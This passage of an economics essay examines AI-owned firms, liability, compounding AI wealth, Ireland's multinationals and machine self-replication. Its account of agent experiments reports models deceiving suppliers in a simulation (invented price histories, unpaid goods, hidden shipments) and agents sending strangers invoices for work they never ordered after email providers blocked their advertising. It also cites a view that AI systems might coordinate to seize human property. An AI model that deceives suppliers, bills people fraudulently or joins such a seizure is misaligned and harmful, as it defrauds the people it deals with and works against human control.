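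That makes sense as a theory of deterrence but is awkward for the human owners. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its high-level AI managers, and describe A-corps as the way AI systems would hold the resources they need. If the managers want computing power and the owners want dividends, the owners have the legal claim, but the managers hold the certificate. Human ownership then lets a court reliably identify who can be sued, but it doesn't ensure that the owners would get much of the profit.

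Deterrence also requires the company to have something to lose. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one business among many of them. Suppose the law requires $10,000 of capital per company, and an owner splits a fleet of delivery robots among 500 companies. If one company's robots cause $1 million of damage, the victims can collect only $10,000 from it, and the owner keeps the profits of the other 499.

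Many of these companies would also run on the same AI model, so a single defect could make them all fail together. Say an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 million of harm. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays for about one a year. If they all come from one shared defect, it pays nothing in most years and then owes $1 billion at once. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. The shared failure happens in 0.1% of years, so that standard would require no capital for it.

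Zucca concludes that the model's developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss the companies using it can't pay. Otherwise, part of each company's profit comes from harm it hasn't paid for, whether the owner is a person or an AI system. Zucca would also add up liability across all the companies one owner controls. Delaware's draft offers some protection against owners splitting liability among companies, because every AIC would need its own application and the committee's approval. A jurisdiction that registered such companies online for a small fee would lack that protection.

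## What would AI owners do with profits, and would their share of wealth grow?

If a court upheld one of these arrangements, an AI system could end up controlling the money of a profitable firm that has no human owner. A human owner would eventually spend the profits on something people want, but the AI system might spend them on computing power, electricity or more firms. It might also save a larger share of its income than people do, which could turn even a small stake into a large one.

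### Customers that aren't human

Many people assume that firms will always need human customers, because otherwise nobody would buy what they make. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this assumption by treating humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb part of what the economy produces in order to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. Economists usually call a sandwich consumption and a replacement chip investment, but here both count as absorption. All output goes to one group or the other:

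Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T).

Y is total output, and Xʰ and Xᵐ are the amounts humans and machines absorb. Lʰ and Lᵐ are their labour, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity, and T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The equation can hold when Xʰ is zero, in which case machines buy everything. A firm needs customers with money. If AI owners receive the profits and spend them on machines, that spending is enough to buy all the output. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, therefore calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand.

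In the simplest version of the model, machines do the same work as people. Suppose one machine does the work of four people, and feeding a person or maintaining a machine takes one unit of output. Land is fixed, so quadrupling labour only doubles output. With everything in millions, output is Y = √(Lʰ + 4Lᵐ), where Lʰ is the number of people and Lᵐ is the number of machines.

| | People | Machines | Output |
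|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.00 million | 0 | 1.00 million |
| As many people as possible | 1.33 million | 0.67 million | 2.00 million |
| Machines only | 0 | 4.00 million | 4.00 million |

Having some machines benefits humans because the land can then feed a third more people, but output is highest when there are no people.

Which row the economy ends up in depends on who owns the land. In the second row, each machine earns exactly its upkeep under competition, while a person gets a quarter of a unit in wages and three quarters in rent. If machines owned the land, people would have only their wages and would starve. Korinek points out that the second row could describe either an economy where people own everything, including the machines, or one where the machines own themselves and are "emancipated but broke".

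The model borrows from Thomas Malthus, who thought population grows until people can barely feed themselves. Rich countries haven't behaved like that for a long time, so the rows show limits, not forecasts. Korinek also proves that in more general economies, if machines keep getting more productive, the human population and the value of its labour shrink toward zero in the long run unless one of three conditions holds. The conditions are that people keep all the property, that AI systems have no use for the land and energy that human goods require, and that human labour is essential for something AI systems need.

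### Steel and mining robots

In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. They could go on trading and expanding indefinitely even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubts that this would happen except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm should ultimately exist because of some human demand. People also funded the first companies, so they should be the "stockholders of last resort" however many layers of funds and subsidiaries come later.

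This could fail if each layer served the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred layers were 99% faithful to the one it served, and the errors multiplied, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive. It could also fail if somebody deliberately created an owner with its own aims. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematics research. If the charity has 0.1% of the money, about 0.1% of the economy works for mathematics and the rest still works for people.

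That is reassuring only if the charity's share stays at 0.1%. If the charity reinvests more of its income than people do, its share will grow.

### What AI agents have done with money so far

Nobody has yet observed an AI system spending its own profits, but several companies have given AI agents money and told them to make more. The best-known example is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the start-up Andon Labs signed the lease, provided $100,000 and employs the staff. The shop's website nevertheless calls it "AI-owned" and signs Luna's name as "Owner".

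By September 2026 the money was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna had stocked the shop with board games, paperbacks and fancy soap dispensers. There were no other customers when the reporter arrived.

Luna was also a surprisingly lenient boss. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Stan reports that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended firing the employee, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

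In late November, Andon Labs gave three of the strongest models $1,000 for each of five online businesses and left them alone for 77 hours. The losses below are from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the sales by model are from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
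| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before computing costs. Astra came first mainly because it spent almost nothing. It turned away a Santa actor who wanted to pay because it applied a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable advertised heavily and sold building-permit reports and funeral programmes.

Three days is very little time to build a business, and many human start-ups lose money for longer. The models do much better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model started with $500 and a vending machine, and after one simulated year they averaged between $9,235 and $14,428. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

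Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that were each given $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing from customers. When email providers blocked one agent's advertising, it sent strangers invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would still deliver those. Two agents billed $12,431 this way before the researchers cancelled the invoices. Most of the agents were idle much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

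These agents all worked for people who had told them to make money, so the experiments are weak evidence of what an AI owner would buy. They suggest that an owner's conduct would depend a lot on which model it was. Given the same instruction, Astra did nothing and Fable bought advertisements. Fable also refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Neon made up two.

It is even less clear whether a model has preferences that would last for decades. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently, as if ranking the outcomes on a single scale. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found the same year that trivial changes in how a survey presents its questions could shift a model's apparent values. An AI owner might also replace its own model with a newer one,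 which might not have the same preferences.

### An AI owner that wants to help people

Developers might train an AI owner to use its profits for people's benefit. It would then resemble the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, except that no human trustee would choose the grants. Such an owner would at least be trying to act for people, which premise 3 of the optimist's argument requires of any shareholder that is not a person.

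An AI owner that wanted to help people would have to decide when to do it. Suppose it has $1 billion and earns 10% a year. If it gives away half its income, it gives $50 million in the first year, and after 50 years it has given about $10.5 billion and still has $11.5 billion. If it gives nothing for 50 years, it has about $117 billion. An owner that cared equally about people alive now and people alive in 50 years might well choose to wait, and until it started giving, nobody could distinguish it from an owner that didn't care about people at all.

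A generous AI owner would also have to know what people want. Luna tried to stock a shop that customers would like, and got it wrong. A shop learns of such mistakes from its sales, but people seldom refuse gifts, so a generous owner could keep giving them things they hardly value. Giving cash would avoid the problem, because recipients would choose what to buy and firms would compete for their money much as if the recipients owned the shares.

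### The most patient owner

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Economists measure patience by a discount factor β, the value today of an extra unit of satisfaction next year. In a steady state, an owner whose spending is constant is content to hold on to capital only if

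β(1 + r) = 1,

where r is the return.

Suppose an AI owner has a β of 0.98 and people have a β of 0.96. The AI owner keeps saving until the return falls to about 2%. People would need a return of about 4.2% to keep their capital, so at 2% they gradually spend it. Eventually the AI owner has all the capital and people live on their wages. Becker's proof assumes that people can't borrow against those wages. If they could, they might also end up owing part of them to the AI owner.

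The return falls in this model because extra capital adds less output when labour is fixed. If machines did all the work, the return might not fall. With standard preferences, each owner's wealth would then grow by a factor of β(1 + r) every year. At a 10% return, the AI owner's wealth would grow by 7.8% a year and people's by 5.6%. The AI owner's share of wealth would still approach 100%, but people would keep getting richer.

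AI systems may be impatient even though they don't age. One that had to finish a task by Friday would care very little about next year. But the result doesn't require the typical AI owner to be patient. If a thousand of them spend everything and one saves, the saver will eventually hold nearly all of their combined wealth. The same is true of people, so the relevant comparison is between the most patient AI owners and the most patient humans.

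### From 1% to half

How long this takes depends on the return and on how much each side spends. Suppose AI owners start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend 40% of their income from capital. If both earn the same return r, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after n years is

(1/99) × [(1 + r)/(1 + 0.6r)]ⁿ.

The two are equal when this ratio reaches one, which takes about 124 years at a 10% return and about 47 years at 30%. The table adds two cases in which people spend less.

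| Share of capital income that people spend | Years to parity at a 10% return | Years to parity at a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 124 | 47 |
| 10% | 503 | 197 |
| 1% | about 5,050 | about 1,990 |

In the first case, human wealth would have grown by a factor of about 1,370 by the time AI owners caught up, so losing half the economy would not make people poor. Workers starve in Korinek's example, and the outcome here differs because this calculation leaves out land. A smaller share still gives people more if the supply of everything they need can grow with the economy, but if they bid against AI owners for a fixed supply of land or energy, how much they get depends on their share of wealth.

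The calculation also assumes that AI systems already own the first 1%, and it isn't obvious how they would get it. They might work for wages, but anyone can make another copy of a capable system, so competition would tend to push its pay down to its running costs. Even a legally free system would then have little left to save. The first stake would more likely come from a person who gave an AI system money, or from a program that kept profits nobody could trace.

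### When capital no longer needs workers

Returns of 30% seem implausibly high because the economy has always been short of workers. In an essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that this shortage used to limit fortunes. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers earned more. This tended to counteract the growth of fortunes through saving. Capital's share of income in developed countries has usually been between 20% and 40%.

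Full automation would remove this correction. Robots can use the extra hammers, and robots can build more robots, so capital would stay productive as it piled up. The capital share would approach 100%, and those who saved most would own a growing share of wealth. Trammell expects nearly all wealth to end up with people who start out rich, save a lot, and can stop themselves and their heirs from spending.

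AI owners would also have to take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, the right stake under this rule is 20% of one's wealth each time, and wealth then grows by about 2% per bet. Staking 60% each time would shrink wealth by about 8% per bet, even though the odds are good.

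Trammell writes mainly about human savers but expects foundations and charitable trusts to gain too, particularly those that spend slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 30% a year would still grow quickly.

thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, a blog reply to the essay, finds it odd to discuss trusts and leave out AI systems. In this view, AI systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them, so if the law let AI systems own capital, they would end up controlling all of it.

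The step about returns seems weaker than the conclusion. An AI system that invests well can also invest for a human client, and Trammell expects everyone with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice. The client would then earn what an AI owner earns, minus a fee. They would still differ in spending, because people have to buy food and an AI owner may have no expenses except those that make it richer.

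### What happened to the landowners

Some writers on AI compare human shareholders to the landowning aristocracies of Europe. In 1750 these families held most of the capital and controlled most governments. They could have financed the factories and railways and owned the industrial economy, but within about 150 years other people owned most of it.

Part of the explanation is that a different kind of capital became valuable. A landlord knew what a field could yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. But he didn't know what a cotton mill could earn on the same field, so he charged the mill owner a market rent and the mill owner kept the rest. Human investors who deal with AI-run firms might know as little about them as the landlord knew about cotton mills.

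The natural way for investors to protect their share of wealth is to own part of every firm, but it is hard to buy into a new sector at the start. Suppose all the firms in an economy are worth $100 and an index fund owns them all. Ten years later these firms are worth $200, while start-ups that the fund could not buy are worth $300. The fund's investors have doubled their money, but their share of the total value of firms has fallen from 100% to 40%.

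Small losses can also add up to a large reduction in the original owners' share of wealth. If the owners of each generation of industry captured 99% of the value of the next, and each generation was much larger than the one before, the original owners' share would fall to about half after 69 generations. If each generation's owners captured only half, this would take one generation.

The comparison has limits. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, such as founders, engineers and skilled workers, whose talents the landowners couldn't own. The decline was also slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880, roughly a century after the first cotton mills, and many of their descendants are rich today.

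The best reply is that people may be able to own the talent this time. If aristocrats had held 90% of the capital, and each had employed industrialists who cared only about enriching him, they would have had 90% of the industrialists and most of the new fortunes. Similarly, AI agents that were loyal to people, and as capable as disloyal ones, would find the new sectors and invest in them on people's behalf. That would stop most of the ways wealth could shift from people to AI owners, but people would still spend a larger share of their returns than AI owners unless they let their agents reinvest nearly everything.

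### Church land and a banker's will

Compounding rarely continues for 124 years without interruption. In the parity calculation, AI owners' wealth grows by about 3.8% a year relative to people's. If AI owners also lost half their wealth once every 20 years, through a war, a theft or a bad investment, parity would take about 1,900 years. An annual tax of about 3.6% on their wealth would prevent parity.

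The medieval Church was well placed to accumulate wealth indefinitely, because it did not die, divide its estate among children or marry into debt. In England it held roughly a quarter of the land in 1086. If its holdings had grown by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, it would have owned about 97% of the land by the 1530s. Historians' rough estimates of its actual share in that decade range from a fifth to a third.

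One reason is that the Church spent its income on clergy, cathedrals and the poor. The law also made it harder for the Church to acquire land. A lord collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir, and he lost them for good when the land went to an abbey. Lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand". Edward I's statute of 1279 allowed lords to seize land that passed to the Church in this way, though later kings sold exemptions. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land. A modern treasury would face the same difficulty with an AI owner, which would never owe inheritance tax.

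Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker, tried to keep his fortune compounding after his death. When he died in 1797, he left most of it, over £600,000, to a trust that would reinvest all its income until every son and grandson then alive had died. The last of them died in 1856. At 5% a year, £600,000 would have grown to more than £10 million by then.

The courts upheld Thellusson's will, but Parliament was alarmed and passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which typically limited such trusts to 21 years after the owner's death. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but legal fees and poor management consumed so much of its growth that his heirs are said to have received little more than he had left. An AI trustee might charge less and manage better. England dropped the limit for most new trusts in 2009 but kept a 21-year limit for charitable ones.

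People stopped the accumulation in these cases because they held political power and the Church and the trust did not. thezvi doubts this would still be true in an economy run by very capable AI systems, and thinks the systems might coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's. The dissolution of the monasteries would then be a precedent for what could happen to people, since it shows that legal title gives little protection to an owner who can't defend it.

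### Would it matter?

Some advocates of legal freedom for AI systems think it could be acceptable for people to end up with a tiny share of wealth, as long as the change was peaceful. They compare advanced AI systems to children, who grow up, acquire property and eventually run the world without asking their parents' permission. If an AI system has a rich mental life and its own preferences, they see no reason to treat its interests as worthless because it runs on chips. The AI owner's 60 units of computing in the food and computing example would then be a benefit rather than a waste.

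Nobody knows whether AI systems have such interests, and today's experiments with vending machines can't settle the question. Even if they do, the optimist claimed that firms would work for people, and changing whose interests count doesn't make that claim true. If we valued whatever the winners want, we would also have to say that no takeover could be bad, even one by owners who gave no weight to us.

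Supporters of this view exclude cases in which AI systems steal people's wealth and leave them destitute. But in Korinek's model, AI owners who pay market prices and honour every contract can still outbid people for land and energy until those people can no longer afford to live.

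## What else ties firms to people if people do not own them?

AI owners would find it hard to outbid people who had plenty to spend, and people have sources of income besides profit. In the imaginary firm with $100 of sales, shareholders got $10, employees got $26 and the government got $2. Customers presumably valued the goods at more than the $100 they paid. Many people who own no shares today still do well out of such firms. If people benefit from firms mostly through wages, taxes and cheap goods, it might not matter much who gets the $10 profit.

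### Who gains when goods get cheaper

When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, rivals usually copy it, and competition passes most of the saving on to customers. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much the innovators keep. He called their gains Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are profits above the normal return on capital that firms earn by capturing some of an innovation's value.

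Let φ be the fraction of the cost saving that the innovator keeps at first, and λ the rate at which it loses that advantage each year. If the saving itself lasts forever and d is the discount rate, the innovator's share of the total value is

φ × d/(d + λ).

Nordhaus estimated φ at about 7% by comparing profits with productivity growth in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and judged λ to be about 20%. With a discount rate of 9%, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or about 2.2%, which matches his published estimate. On an innovation worth $1 billion, the innovators would keep $22 million and their customers would get the rest. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

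The 20% for λ was a judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At 5%, the innovators' share would still be only 4.5%. A bigger problem is that the estimate is an average over a period that ended in 2001, and some firms keep far more. If, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, AI firms' costs keep falling as they learn from their own work, rivals might take a long time to catch up. With φ at 50% and λ at 5%, the innovators would keep 32%.

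The 2.2% is the owners' share of the value of innovation, not their share of income. It excludes the normal return on capital, which makes up much of ordinary profit, so somebody who owned all the capital could collect 40% of national income while capturing very little of the value of innovation. The other 98% of that value goes to whoever buys the goods, so if AI owners do most of the buying, they will get most of that too.

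### The human share of income

A simple formula shows how much income people would have left. Let a be the capital share, s the part of all capital that non-human owners hold, and t the part of those owners' income that the government taxes and passes on to people. If total income is 1, non-human owners earn s × a and keep s × a × (1 − t) after tax. People get everything else, so the human share is

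1 − s × a × (1 − t).

The table shows where people's income comes from in two cases, per $100 in the economy. The tax rate is 20% in both.

| | Non-human owners hold 50% of capital, capital share 40% | Non-human owners hold 90% of capital, capital share 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60.00 | $5.00 |
| Income from people's own capital | $20.00 | $9.50 |
| Tax on non-human owners | $4.00 | $17.10 |
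| **Human share** | **$84.00** | **$31.60** |

In the first case, people could lose half of all capital and still get 84% of income, mostly because they still have wages. In the second case, they get about 32%, and more than half of that comes from taxes.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the historical range of capital's share of income at 30–40%. The paper replies to Trammell's argument that full automation would take the share toward 100%. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI could raise it to 50%, 60% or even 70%. If the share reached 70% and non-human owners held 90% of capital, people would receive 37% of all income.

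Albrecht argues that capital's share of income can approach 100% only if machines replace workers perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps earning more than savers require, no matter how much of it exists. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete. If a $100 chip loses half its value in a year, it has to earn $50 that year before its owner makes any profit.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, takes more seriously the possibility that machines could fully replace workers. If AI systems and robots can do any job, a worker's labour is worth no more than the cost of having a machine do it, and that cost keeps falling. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad. Korinek agrees but points out that horses have one too, and the combustion engine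 still greatly reduced their value. In one scenario, wages grow for some years and then collapse before automation is complete. In another, where some tasks always need people, wages collapse but later recover as capital becomes plentiful and labour becomes scarce again.

The formula assumes that all capital earns the same return, that people receive all the wages, and that the tax doesn't shrink the economy. If AI systems kept their own pay, people would get less. The formula also treats people as one group, so even at 84%, a few families could own nearly everything that people still own.

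The riskiest assumption may be that relative prices stay fixed. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the human share falls from 84% to 31.6%. People's income rises from 84 to 316, which would make them almost four times as rich if relative prices stayed fixed. But Korinek suggests that computers and robots could become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. If the things people buy became more than about 3.8 times as expensive relative to output as a whole, people would be poorer than before.

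### Ireland, where outsiders own much of the profit

People in Ireland already live among very profitable firms that they mostly don't own. American technology and drug companies have large operations there, and their profits belong largely to shareholders abroad. Those shareholders are human, but an Irish nurse with no shares gains no more from a dividend paid to someone in California than from one paid to an AI owner.

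Sectors dominated by foreign-owned multinationals produced 50.4% of Ireland's value added in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Gross Value Added by Activity* (2026). Wages made up only 28.8% of value added in the whole economy, while profits and self-employed income made up 48.8%, according to the office's *GDP by Incomes* (2026). Depreciation made up most of the rest.

Because of these firms, Irish GDP is a poor guide to what residents earn. The Central Statistics Office therefore publishes a modified gross national income (GNI\*). The 2025 figures below come from its *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

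| | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Less net income paid abroad, mainly profit | −172.4 |
| Less depreciation on research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Less income of companies that moved only their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Less depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| Modified national income | 334.0 |

Modified national income was 55.4% of GDP, but almost €80 billion of the difference was depreciation rather than income received by outsiders. If we subtract the same depreciation from GDP, residents got about 64% of the income.

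People in Ireland benefit from foreign-owned multinationals largely through jobs and taxes. In 2024, these firms made trading profits of €292 billion in Ireland, paid their staff there €48.0 billion, and owed €24.6 billion in corporation tax, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Pay and corporation tax together were about €73 billion, equal to a quarter of the profits. The staff paid €10.4 billion of their wages in income tax.

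The ten companies that paid the most tax in Ireland are a better guide to a highly automated economy. In 2025 they paid €18.6 billion in corporation tax, 56% of the national total, and €3.7 billion in wages for about 28,000 jobs. Irish residents therefore gained five times as much from taxing these companies as from working for them. This makes Ireland's public finances depend on decisions by ten boards of directors.

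Ireland's experience is encouraging, but its circumstances are unusually favourable. Much of the profit comes from patents and sales in other countries, and companies report it in Ireland partly because the tax is low. The Irish gave up little of their own land or energy for the tax revenue, and other governments lost some of it. Foreign-owned multinationals paid an effective rate of 10.0% in 2024, half the rate in the formula's examples. The largest groups now owe a top-up under the international minimum tax, which helped bring in a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

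### Customers without money

Customers discipline a firm by taking their money elsewhere, so their influence depends on how much they spend. Suppose a power company sells 95% of its electricity to data centers and 5% to households. If bad service drives away a fifth of the households, the company loses 1% of its sales. If a data center that accounts for a tenth of sales leaves, the company loses ten times as much. It would have good reason to put the data center's complaints first, whether its shareholders were people or AI systems.

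Competition doesn't change this. A rival might win the households with better service, but only if serving them were more profitable than selling the same electricity to a data center.

Ireland's history shows that markets can leave people hungry when they have no money. In 1846, merchants shipped Irish grain to Britain while people starved nearby, because families whose potatoes had failed couldn't pay for other food. The merchants were following the normal business practice of selling to people who could pay. A ban on exports would probably not have ended the famine, since from 1847 Ireland imported more grain than it exported.

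### Would firms run out of buyers?

A popular reply is that firms can't let people become poor, because then nobody would buy what they make. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, tests this idea with an imagined island of 100 workers and ten owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' equipment. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

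When nets start catching fish by themselves, the workers all move to picking coconuts, and cheap fish may even make them better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut picker. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most machines stand idle.

The island's economy shrinks because income moves from people who spend it to people who don't. In Imas's numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a capital share of a, the average is

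m = 0.9(1 − a) + 0.2a.

People also spend a basic amount B that doesn't depend on their income. If firms make only what people buy, output is

Y = B/(1 − m).

Before automation, the capital share is 40% and B is 38, so m is 0.62 and output is 100. After automation, the capital share is 95% and m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise B to 40, but output still drops to about 52. B rises so little because Imas assumes people eventually have enough of things. For example, the price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody uses 40,000 times as much at home.

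The point at which output starts to shrink depends heavily on that assumption. If B rises only to 40, output shrinks once labour's share of income drops below 57%. If cheap goods double B to 76, labour's share would have to fall below about 6% before output shrank. Imas thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want, automation will probably be gradual, and governments would step in before things got that bad.

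The calculation also ignores what happens to the 80 cents that owners save. Normally their savings would pay for new buildings and machines, and the builders' sales would replace the lost sales of fish. Imas's longer version includes this investment, which starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. Imas doubts that firms could find so many profitable projects when consumers are buying less. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

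But the investment may not depend on consumers, because AI owners could spend their profits on machines, as in Korinek's model, where machines can buy everything. If owners spent 90 cents of each extra dollar on machines instead of 20 cents on fish, m would be 0.9 and demand would be 400, which is probably more than the economy could produce.

In Imas's version, the owners of firms lose money when their customers become poor, which gives them a reason to support some kind of redistribution. If machines replace the lost demand, the economy recovers, but the workers stay poor and the owners no longer have that reason to help them.

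No single firm ever had a very strong reason to pay its workers more so that they would buy more from it. Suppose a supermarket chain with 1% of all consumer spending pays its workers an extra $100. They spend $90 of it, and about 90 cents comes back to the chain. The chain would be much better off if other firms paid the higher wages.

Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy because people save too little. Durable software competes with the programmers who would otherwise write new software, so wages fall. Young people save out of their wages, so lower wages leave less money for investment. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, while wages fall by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. AI owners who reinvested most of their profits would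 prevent this shortage of capital, though they would then own the capital.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

When people get more than half their income from taxes on AI owners, as in the formula's second case, they depend on the government being willing to share the money. Some writers on AI doubt that it would be. They call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for ordinary people than countries without them.

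The argument is that a government gains less from looking after people when their work is no longer needed. Suppose a child's schooling costs $120,000 and raises the tax she will pay over her life by $200,000. Even a selfish government would pay for it. If machines do all the work, her schooling brings in no extra tax, while the same money might earn a return if the government spent it on a power station for AI firms. People also lose bargaining power, because a strike by workers nobody needs puts no pressure on anyone.

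Evidence from resource-rich countries partly supports this. The Democratic Republic of Congo has enormous mineral wealth, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But Oman and Equatorial Guinea had very different outcomes, even though both had long-ruling autocrats and about $8,000 a year in resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

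The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had good reason to win popular support by providing clinics and schools. If that is right, autocrats share resource wealth when they fear their people, and they may have less reason to share it if AI systems can also do the work of soldiers and police.

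Researchers disagree about how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past in a 2011 study and found no sign that oil and minerals made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes when the government itself gets the money, as it would by taxing AI owners heavily.

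Norway shows that a government can get a great deal of such money and still serve its people. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund. At the end of 2024 the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or 3.5 million kroner per resident. The guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly 106,000 kroner per resident. At a 78% tax rate, people in the formula's second case would receive 81% of all income instead of 32%, while owning only a tenth of the capital.

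This was easier for Norway because the oil lay under its seabed, so companies that disliked the tax couldn't take the oil elsewhere. Ireland taxes its multinationals lightly partly because they could move their business abroad. AI firms would probably fall in between, since a data center is hard to move but software and patents are not.

Norway was also a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil in 1969, and the oil didn't replace its workers. Most Norwegians kept working in other industries and paying tax on their wages, so the government still had good reason to educate them. If AI firms provided nearly all of a government's revenue, its people might keep their votes, provided they kept political control at all, but they would lose the economic leverage that comes from funding the government.

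## Is human ownership enough to keep firms producing for people?

Firms could stop serving people even if every share belonged to a human being or to a fund that acts for one, which would make premise 3 of the optimist's argument true. The machines that do the work might use more and more of the output to make other machines, or managers might become so fast and so hard to follow that the owners lose control of them.

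### An economy where machines copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, put the first danger into a standard model of competitive markets. Consumers own all the firms and all the electricity. Firms combine hardware H with electricity E to make F(H, E) units of output, and doubling both inputs doubles the output. Each unit of output can become either a consumption good or a new machine. Machines last for one round of production, so a steady economy has to replace all of them every time. With a fixed supply of one unit of electricity, people get

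C = F(H, 1) − H,

and they are best off with the number of machines that makes C as large as possible.

The table uses an invented economy in which H machines and 100 units of electricity make 400H/(H + 100) units of output.

| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

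People do best with 100 machines. With 300, the economy makes 50% more output, but all of it goes into replacing the machines.

The AI software on each machine decides how to divide the machine's output. An AI with parameter h first makes h new machines, installs a copy of itself on each, and turns the remaining output into consumption goods. The efficient AI has h = 1, so it replaces itself exactly once. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it. Ely and Szentes regard this arrangement as a best case for humans. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine with a different h. The economy is stable if such mutants die out or stay rare.

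### Why prices work when buyers can read the software

In the efficient version of the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good each cost $1. A firm buys a machine and one unit of electricity for $2. The machine makes one copy of itself and one consumption good, and the firm sells both for a total of $2. Profit is zero, and people live on the $100 they earn from their electricity.

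A mutant with h = 1.2 would use the same electricity to make 1.2 copies and only 0.8 consumption goods. If buyers can read its software, they can refuse to pay anything for the copies. Running the mutant would then cost the firm $1 in electricity and earn it 80 cents, so the firm would leave the mutant unplugged, and the mutant would make no copies.

Without the low price, the mutant would spread, because the firm would break even if the copies sold for $1 each like any other machine. Other efficient equilibria have prices that don't penalize mutants, so Ely and Szentes prove only that some efficient equilibria are stable when software is transparent.

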